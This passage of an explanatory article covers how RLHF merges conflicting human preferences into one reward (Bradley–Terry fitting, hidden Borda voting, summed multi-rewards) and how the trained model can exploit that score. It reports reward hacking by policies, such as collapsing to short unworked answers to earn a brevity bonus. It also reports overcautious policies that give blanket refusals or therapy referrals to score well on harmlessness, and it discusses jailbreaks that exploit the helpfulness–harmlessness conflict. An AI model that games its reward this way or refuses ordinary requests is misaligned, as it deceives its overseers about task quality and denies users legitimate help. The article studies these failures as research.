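# Combining conflicting human preferences into one reward, and how the trained model can be exploited

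## How many preferences become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

Each answer gets one score, but that score has to reflect many preferences. Users want help, developers want the model to refuse dangerous requests, and two people comparing the same two answers often choose differently. Aggregation is any step that turns several preferences, criteria or reward signals into one number. The method matters little when the inputs agree, but when they conflict, some person or aim loses out, often without anyone having decided that it should. Researchers disagree about the cause of the problem. Some blame a voting rule implicit in how the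 score is produced, others blame adding rewards together, and a third group argues that certain aims need a priority over the rest that no weight can give them.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual order of training. A language model already trained on a large body of text first learns to imitate answers that people wrote as demonstrations. People then compare pairs of answers, because qualities such as politeness, tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

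*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for its HH-RLHF dataset ("HH" for helpful and harmless). Crowdworkers chatted with language models and saw two candidate replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with something and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke a harmful reply, such as assistance with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* of the two, which then counted as the worse one. The first batch of data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Two later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons.

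Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply, discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so a clear preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked. In red-teaming, workers picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations grew more harmful and the data give little guidance on what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers later regretted this and advised others to collect harmlessness data differently.

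The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each response one number. It is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two replies, and the chance that a person prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting then means minimising a loss over all the comparisons:

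$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the reply that won, $y_l$ the reply that lost, and $\sigma$ the logistic curve from the formula above. The loss is large when the model scores the losing reply well above the winner. Only differences enter, so adding ten points to every reply changes nothing, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out.

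Suppose 70 of 100 comparisons favour A over B. The loss for that pair is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. This gap is the same whether 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, or all 100 lean towards A and would each choose it seven times in ten. The scores therefore don't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person.

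The last step trains the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The objective is a high average score minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so a policy that drifts far enough may find replies that score well because of the reward model's errors. The penalty is meant to prevent this, and how much it helps depends on $\tau$. Bai and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 and typically saw divergences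 below 100, which makes the penalty less than 0.1 points. They suspected it was unnecessary.

Many recent systems carry out this last step with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train an extra model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of replies to the same prompt (64 per question in the original work) and compares them with each other. Each reply receives an "advantage":

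$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which a reply's reward is above or below the group's average. If four replies earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the mean is 1.5 and the sample standard deviation is 1, so three replies get −0.5 and the last gets +1.5. Training makes the last reply more probable and the others less so, with a cap on the size of each update. The formula doesn't depend on what went into $r_i$, so the last reply gets +1.5 whether it earned its 3 by being correct or by being short and tidy.

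### Where the conflicts merge

Conflict can enter the number at several points, and what a developer could still recover afterwards differs from one to the next.

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. They called this poor, but suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was an unlucky one. They did not filter workers by agreement, and at an early stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. The reward model receives a conversation and two replies, with no information about who judged them.

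Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context: anything that influenced a comparison but that the reward model does not see. They imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less. That is a slight gain for the majority and a serious loss for the students who need the money, and the fitted score registers only that most comparisons went against the grant. (Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model to such pooled data ranks replies by a voting rule, the Borda count.)

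Conflict between criteria would remain even if one perfectly consistent person had labelled everything. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the data were labelled under different instructions, and Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both. Reward models trained on only one part did significantly *worse than chance* on the other, meaning they tended to rank the replies backwards. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives an example in which a user makes a request about an email. The harmlessness-only reward model scores a refusal higher, apparently on grounds of privacy. The helpfulness-only model scores the informative reply higher, and so does the model trained on both parts, though it gives that reply a lower score than the helpfulness-only model does. HH-RLHF is still in use. Tanwar and Atanasova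 count more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and more than 501 public reward models trained on it.

The labelling criterion can still be partly inferred from the conversation, though. Requests for a recipe look different from requests for help with a robbery, and Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may first classify a conversation as one kind or the other and then score it accordingly. If so, most of the damage from merging occurs on prompts that are hard to classify.

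Pooling two criteria always gives each a weight, whether or not anyone chooses it. Bai and colleagues tried setting the weight explicitly, using a loss of the form $\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$ with $\lambda$ from 1 to 10. If developers leave $\lambda$ at 1, the weight depends on how many comparisons of each kind are in the data. Across the three batches of HH-RLHF, helpfulness comparisons outnumber red-teaming ones by nearly three to one.

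The remaining place is the most visible. Developers often have several separate reward signals for the same reply, such as a check that an answer is correct and another that it follows the required format. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe an aggregation rule in general as a function $f$ that takes the list of rewards and returns one number. Developers choose it project by project, they report, from weighted sums, constraints and various ways of putting the signals on a common scale. The weighted sum, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives it, is

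$$r_{\text{sum}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

so each signal counts in proportion to its weight $w$, and a surplus on one can pay for a shortfall on another. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, the common practice is to add the rewards up and hand the total to GRPO, often without asking whether GRPO suits such a total.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) documents a deliberate trade-off between performance and readability. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, was trained only on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, weighted equally. Because the model had been mixing English and Chinese in its written reasoning, the developers added a reward to R1's total for keeping to one language. Their tests showed that this slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people found the result more readable. They handled helpfulness and safety differently, giving each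 its own reward model and drawing the preference reward for each prompt from only one of them. The same policy therefore learned from both, though the two rewards were never added together for a single reply.

Separate signals keep their individual values until they are added together, so a developer who regrets the weights can change them and train again. HH-RLHF keeps its two parts in labelled subsets, so anyone can still split them, as Tanwar and Atanasova did. Differences between raters are harder to recover, because judgements pooled anonymously don't record which rater made them.

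### What it means to exploit the merged score

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward while doing worse by the intended aim. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

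$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one of $J_1$ and $J_2$ and lowers the other. Normally $J_1$ is the proxy used in training and $J_2$ is what people want.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot that can choose among three rooms. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot earns one point for any room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns the robot 2 points, while cleaning only the kitchen earns it 1, yet the owner values the attic and bedroom together at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. Weighting the rooms equally therefore reverses the owner's preference. It would not have done so if the kitchen had been worth 2 to the owner.

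If policies may randomise freely between behaviours, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every reward is therefore hackable, so calling one hackable tells us very little. The important question is whether training actually moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The definition leaves that open, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge when they call it conservative.

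Li and colleagues write the true reward as $J_2$, a second function of the same signals, and training has no access to it. Merging preferences adds a difficulty because somebody has to supply $J_2$, and people who disagree about how much brevity or caution is worth will disagree about that function as well. In an early result from Bai and colleagues, for example, many policies came to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers explained that a reply like "I can't answer that" probably suffices for a very good score on red-teaming prompts and is easier to learn than being useful. The policies had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Someone who cares mainly about usefulness would call this reward hacking, while someone who cares only about avoiding harm might not object.

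People who disagree about how to weight the objectives can all accept a Pareto improvement, which is a change that does better on one objective and no worse on any other. A policy is Pareto optimal when no such improvement remains, but it can still be useless. If every attempt to engage with a user slightly lowers measured harmlessness, a policy that refuses everything is Pareto optimal. Li and colleagues make the more general point that Pareto optimality among reward signals is not sufficient when the true reward is something other than the signals themselves.

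Three parties can exploit a merged score, each by different means. One is the policy during training. This can happen without intent, because optimisation favours whatever scores well, including responses the reward model overrates. To look for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, having found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

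After deployment, a user can change only the input, not the score or the policy. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a response its developers trained it to withhold. Siththaranjan and colleagues build on an earlier argument that many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness, and infer that hidden context is part of the reason these jailbreaks work.

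Raters can change the reward itself before the policy is trained on it. A rater who expects to be outvoted may do better by exaggerating than by answering honestly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled preference learning can create this incentive. The penalty for straying from the reference policy restrains the policy during training, but it doesn't correct a reward that a rater has already distorted.

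## The view that pooled preferences amount to a hidden vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons settles those people's disagreements by a vote, under a rule the developer never chose. On this view, the problem arises before anyone adds two rewards together, and the natural remedy is for the developer to choose the rule deliberately.

### From hidden context to a Borda count

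Ordinary preference learning assumes that each response $a$ has a utility $u(a)$. Siththaranjan and colleagues write $u(a,z)$ instead, where $z$ is the hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion in the labelling instructions, the date, or the random error in one person's judgement on one occasion. The reward model can learn only from the pooled win rate

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\right]$$

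This is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ across all contexts, with a tie counting as half a win. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate over the whole set $\mathcal{A}$ of responses:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The sum includes the comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as one half. In an ordinary election, the same rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower, then adds up the points.

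The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under these ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score $r(a)$ leaves the loss unchanged. Working out that condition gives

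$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The left side is the response's actual average win rate, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. The right side rises whenever $r(a)$ rises, so a higher Borda count requires a higher score. The predictions for individual pairs may be wrong, as long as each response's predicted average matches its actual average.

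The identity long predates language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, list several rediscoveries, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for RLHF. They also explain that the rule favours wide acceptance over strong support. A reply that nobody much minds can beat one that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options.

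Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can look like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, doing this before fitting the reward changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

Real reward models have limited data and must generalise from one response to another, so the theorem describes them only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked it on a toy problem in which each alternative is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable makes its utility either $2a$ or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore equals $a$ throughout, but the Borda count falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 as $a$ crosses 0.8, because alternatives above that point lose to nearly everything half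 of the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

### Why strong preferences count for too little

The hidden vote is sometimes harmless. Suppose each person's utility for a response is a shared value plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild further condition, the fitted scores then rank responses by their average utility. Ordinary noise in people's judgements often has roughly this form. The two rankings can differ when people disagree much more about one response than about another, or when their disagreement is lopsided.

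Their college-admissions chatbot is a case of this kind. The numbers here are only illustrative. Say 80% of customers come from well-off families and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant instead of something else, while the other 20% gain 20 units. On average, mentioning the grant is worth

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$$

units per customer. But 80% of comparisons go against it, and the Bradley–Terry fit scores the reply without the grant about 1.4 points higher.

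Now suppose the grant is worth only 2 units to the students who need it. The average becomes −0.4, so leaving the grant out is the better policy. The comparisons are still 80 to 20, because each customer still prefers the same reply. No method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases, however much data it has.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with an even smaller example. One response is worth 0 to everyone. The other is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the rest in one possible world, and 1 to half and −3 to the rest in another. Its average value is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second, but raters split evenly in both, and their comparisons don't record how strongly they prefer one response to the other. If people instead gave numerical ratings on a common scale, fitting those ratings by least squares would recover the average.

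There is also an exact formula for what Borda keeps. For each context $z$, let $F_z$ turn a utility into its percentile among all the responses as judged in that context. Then

$$BC(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[F_z\big(u(a,z)\big)\right]$$

Borda averages percentiles, while expected utility averages the utilities themselves. If a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, a response that moves from average to one standard deviation above average gains 34 percentile points. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three gains only about 2 points, so an intense preference counts for little more than a firm one under Borda.

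Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A rule that fully weighted the strength of people's preferences would also benefit a small group that badly wants abusive content.

The Borda count can rank responses differently from average utility even when every majority vote agrees with the averages, so majority rule is not the only cause of these mismatches. In another of their examples, response $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $c$, which is the same order. But the Borda counts are 0.57 for $a$, 0.60 for $b$ and 0.33 for $c$. Response $b$ wins because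 90% of people prefer it to $c$, while only 60% prefer $a$ to $c$.

### How a garbled answer can decide the vote

The same effect can arise when helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Suppose a dangerous request has three possible responses: a full harmful answer (J), a refusal (R), and a garbled attempt at the harmful answer (B). Raters judging helpfulness prefer J, then B, then R. Raters judging harmlessness prefer R, then J, then B, perhaps because the garbled version is offensive as well as dangerous. Each group supplies half the labels.

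| | against J | against R | against B | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Raters are evenly split between J and R. J still scores higher overall because both groups prefer it to B, while only the harmlessness raters prefer R to B. Without B, J and R would tie, so whether the reward favours compliance or refusal depends on including a response that nobody ranks first.

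The Bradley–Terry fit scores J about 0.76 points above R, which predicts that raters will choose J 68% of the time. They actually choose it 50% of the time. Training can then magnify the gap. Under the objective with a penalty of weight $\tau$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of J against R by $e^{0.76/\tau}$, which is roughly 1,900 when $\tau = 0.1$.

In this example, R ranks first only if more than two-thirds of the labels are for harmlessness. If the pool contains eight different garbled answers instead of one, all in the position the single one held in both rankings, that share must exceed nine-tenths, even though the direct comparison between J and R hasn't changed.

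Voting theorists call this weakness a failure of independence of clones. Two options are clones if every voter ranks them both above or both below any third option. J and B are clones because the helpfulness raters put both above R and the harmlessness raters put both below it. Halpern and colleagues consider the problem especially natural for language models, whose samples tend to cluster around a few answers in many wordings. An answer's reward is then affected by how often it appears in the comparison pool, even though that frequency partly reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the responses.

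The bias doesn't always favour harm. If B is instead a rude, preachy refusal that both groups rank just below R, the same arithmetic gives R 0.67 and J 0.50. Whoever assembles the comparison pool can therefore shift the reward in either direction without changing any labels.

The example requires both kinds of label on the same prompt, but in HH-RLHF they are mostly on different prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed Bai and colleagues' suspicion that reward models trained on the original data distinguish the two types of prompt and score each by its own criterion. For their own experiments, they removed this safeguard by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. When raters conflict, as in the grant example, there is no such safeguard unless the prompt also reveals who is judging.

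### Choosing the rule on purpose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that if a vote is taking place anyway, its rule deserves some thought. They think social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, should guide developers on whom to ask, what form of feedback to collect and how to combine it.

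Their example shows how much the result can depend on the rule. Of 23 voters, four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

- The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs elects B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so they form a cycle, and the rule breaks it by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B.

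Each option can win on the same ballots, depending on the rule. Every rule is also open to criticism, because of a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a method that works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimity, and orders A and B based only on how people rank A against B. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all of these conditions. Conitzer and colleagues take the usual lesson to be that the last condition has to be dropped, so a non-dictatorial rule must allow third options some influence. The J, R and B example is therefore less damning than it first looks. Sensitivity to clones is a narrower complaint, which a developer can reasonably make against Borda in particular.

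Some alternative rules need no new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues work out which rules a developer could compute from pooled pairwise win rates alone. These include Copeland and the maximin rule, which scores an option by its worst head-to-head result. Among rules that award points by place in a ranking, only Borda can be computed this way. Other rules need information about whole rankings, which anonymous pairwise labels don't preserve.

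Conitzer and colleagues sketch several designs. In one, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In another, a model predicts how each kind of person would rate a response, and a chosen rule combines the predictions for a representative sample of the population. They also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters. The system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately, and then learn how to combine those ratings. Helpfulness and harmlessness could then be two voters with an explicit rule for combining their ratings, though someone would still have to decide what happens when the two disagree and there is no third voter to break the tie.

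*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) extends the argument from rules to goals. It studies how the loss from RLHF falls on each participant or group, and proposes treating several aims, such as maximising total utility or limiting the harm to anyone, as different choices from a single set of possible impacts on people.

### How much average utility the vote can cost

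Examples show that the hidden vote can go wrong, but not how badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all populations of users, of

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of what was possible.

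Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each person, in a given context, always picks the response with the higher utility, which makes Borda's distortion infinite. Gölz and colleagues instead let each user choose with some randomness, preferring $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities. This randomness helps because people with a slight preference choose against it more often than people with a strong one, so the win rates contain some information about how strong the preferences are.

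They don't carry enough of it. Take $\beta = 4.6$, at which a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one about 1% of the time. Suppose 2.3% of users get utility 1 from response $a$ and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets 0.01 from every response except $a$. The few devoted users pull $a$'s win rate up just enough to balance the mild dislike of the many, and every pair of responses splits 50 to 50. Yet $a$'s average utility is 0.023 and that of the others is 0.0098. With one comparison per user, no method can pick out $a$ except by luck. When there are many responses, guessing costs a factor of about 2.34. In general no method can guarantee a distortion below

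$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

Gölz and colleagues then compare RLHF with Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method that Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses win rates directly, without scores. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose a policy, a judge draws one response from each, and a random user picks the better one. A player's payoff is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time on average. If the developer limits how far the trained policy may stray from the reference policy, both players must choose policies within that limit.

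On the 23 ballots above, the equilibrium is to answer B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. This mixture wins exactly as often as it loses against each of the three options. C, the Borda winner, appears only 9% of the time. When this rule has no limit on distance, voting theorists call it maximal lotteries.

The proof of the method's guarantee is short. The trained policy must win at least half its contests against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, $U^*$. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $L = 1/4$. Let $\ell$ be its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. For utilities between 0 and 1, straight lines bound the curve:

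$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u - \ell\,v)$$

Here $u$ is a user's utility for the Nash policy's response and $v$ is the same user's utility for the rival policy's response. Averaged over users and responses, the left side is at least zero, so $L\,U_{\text{Nash}} \ge \ell\,U^*$. The distortion is therefore at most $L/\ell$, which equals $D(\beta)$, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. The corresponding proof for Borda has to use the bound twice, which gives $D(\beta)^2$.

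| | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\beta$ |
| Nash method | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Lower bound for any method, one comparison per user | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |

At $\beta = 4.6$, the Nash method guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove a guarantee of about 18% for RLHF without a limit on distance.

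The exponential entry comes from a case with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Nearly all the comparisons are between $c$ and either $a$ or $b$, and $c$ is a popular response that the reference policy almost never produces. Most users get utility 1 from $c$, $1/\beta$ from $a$ and 0 from $b$, while a tiny minority values only $b$. Because of that minority, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, so $b$ gets a higher score than $a$. The limit keeps the trained policy from moving to $c$, so it moves to $b$ instead. With $\beta = 4.6$ and a minority of 3.5%, $a$'s average utility is about 6 times $b$'s. With $\beta = 10$, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and the ratio is about 500.

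RLHF does even worse if the developer doesn't choose the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues show that for some ways of drawing pairs, RLHF's distortion is unbounded even with $\beta$ fixed, while the Nash guarantee still holds.

This failure depends on a mismatch in which raters compare responses that the policy will hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how RLHF fares when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Haghtalab, one of those colleagues, later worked with Oko, Ulichney and others on *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which centres on the same mismatch between the sampled training data and the model's outputs before RLHF. The paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps how extreme a reward can be, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is therefore best read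 as a warning about how developers sample comparisons, and is weaker evidence that RLHF serves the average user badly in practice. Without any limit on distance, RLHF's disadvantage doesn't depend on the mismatch, but it is far smaller.

### What a better rule would change

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the Nash guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so a policy can do well on average and still serve some group badly. They propose using some of the context that pooling hides. Many chatbots can access a user's settings, instructions and saved history, so one policy can serve different users differently. Their algorithm learns such a policy from one comparison per user and matches the optimal bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap.

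They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The algorithm learned from one simulated comparison per respondent, and held-out ratings showed how satisfied each group would be. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under the Nash method. The gain is modest and the problem is small, but the test measures utility directly, while most of this literature offers only bounds. The college chatbot would benefit in the same way if it knew which students had low incomes, because it could mention the grant only to them.

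Knowing the user helps much less with a dangerous request. A user who asks for J prefers J, so a policy that gives each group its favourite response would provide it. The usual reason to refuse is that J could harm someone else, who may not be among the users whose utility the method averages. Even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 could therefore comply.

Changing the voting rule changes the outcome of the J, R and B example, but only for some label shares. Under the Nash method with no limit on distance, B does not affect the contest between J and R, so the policy always refuses if harmlessness supplies more than half the labels. Borda requires more than two-thirds for refusal, so the choice of rule decides the outcome between those two shares. Below one half, the Nash method gives the harmful answer every time. At exactly one half, any mixture of J and R is an equilibrium, including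 one that always complies.

None of this shows that a better rule would protect a model from attack. The headline bounds assume unlimited comparisons. Gölz and colleagues also give versions for finite data, but both kinds concern average utility on one prompt at a time and set aside how a model generalises from its training prompts to new ones. A jailbreak is typically a new prompt, written so that the model's training generalises poorly to it. Brodkey and colleagues prove limits on what they call "exploitability", but they mean the largest margin by which users would prefer some other fixed policy, which has nothing to do with manipulation by a user. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a jailbreak experiment, but they penalised responses on which the labels disagreed and did not compare Borda with the Nash method.

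## The view that a summed reward favours the easier objective

Researchers who hold this view focus on a step after rating, when developers add several reward signals into one total. A point counts the same whichever signal it came from, so training favours the points that are easiest to earn. As a result, a policy can neglect an aim that nobody disputes, even when every signal measures what it should.

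Li and colleagues give an example in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, must find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model works through the problem in 205 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) and correctly answers 4. After training on correctness plus a bonus for responses under 200 tokens, it answers 1 in 8 tokens, with no working. The answer checker was sound and brevity is a reasonable goal, so neither reward was at fault by itself.

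### How a total hides where the points came from

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a response's reward profile as the list of separate rewards it earns. In the paper's maths experiments, the profile has three entries: one each for a correct answer, the required format and keeping within a length limit. A correct answer that runs too long and ignores the format has the profile [1, 0, 0], while a wrong answer that runs too long in the right format has [0, 1, 0]. With equal weights both total 1, and the training algorithm receives only the total, so it cannot distinguish them. Yuan and colleagues call this profile aliasing. A wrong answer that meets both the format and length requirements totals 2, more than either.

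Aliasing need not cause harm, because a response that earns all three rewards still totals 3, more than any other response. The harm comes when the policy learns format and length first, because they are easy to get right on every prompt. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so once most responses meet the format and length objectives but are wrong, many groups contain no correct response to learn from. Yuan and colleagues call this second stage shortcut lock-in.

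In one of their runs, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Each group held eight responses, so if every problem had the same success rate, the share of groups with no correct answer would have grown from about 9% to about 47% in those five steps. In such groups, the accuracy reward has no effect on the update.

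The length reward in this run gave full marks to responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, so a long and careful solution could still earn the full reward. Response lengths collapsed anyway, presumably because a short response is the safest way to finish in the required format before the limit.

### A model with two signals

Li and colleagues reduce the problem to one prompt and two all-or-nothing rewards. The primary reward is for the most important aim, such as correctness, and the auxiliary reward is for an extra, such as brevity. The policy chooses among three actions, one of which earns nothing. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward and occasionally earns the primary one too, just as a bare guess is sometimes right. The primary action is a real attempt to earn the primary reward, but it may fail.

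Two numbers describe the prompt. The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance of earning both rewards at once, and it is the same for both actions. The primary success rate $\rho$ is how often the primary action earns the primary reward in the remaining cases. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the outcomes are:

| | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
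| Auxiliary action | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Primary action | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The auxiliary action has the higher expected sum, although it earns the primary reward only 10% of the time, while the primary action earns it 91% of the time. The gap between the sums is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, here 0.09, and comes entirely from the cases in which the primary action earns no reward.

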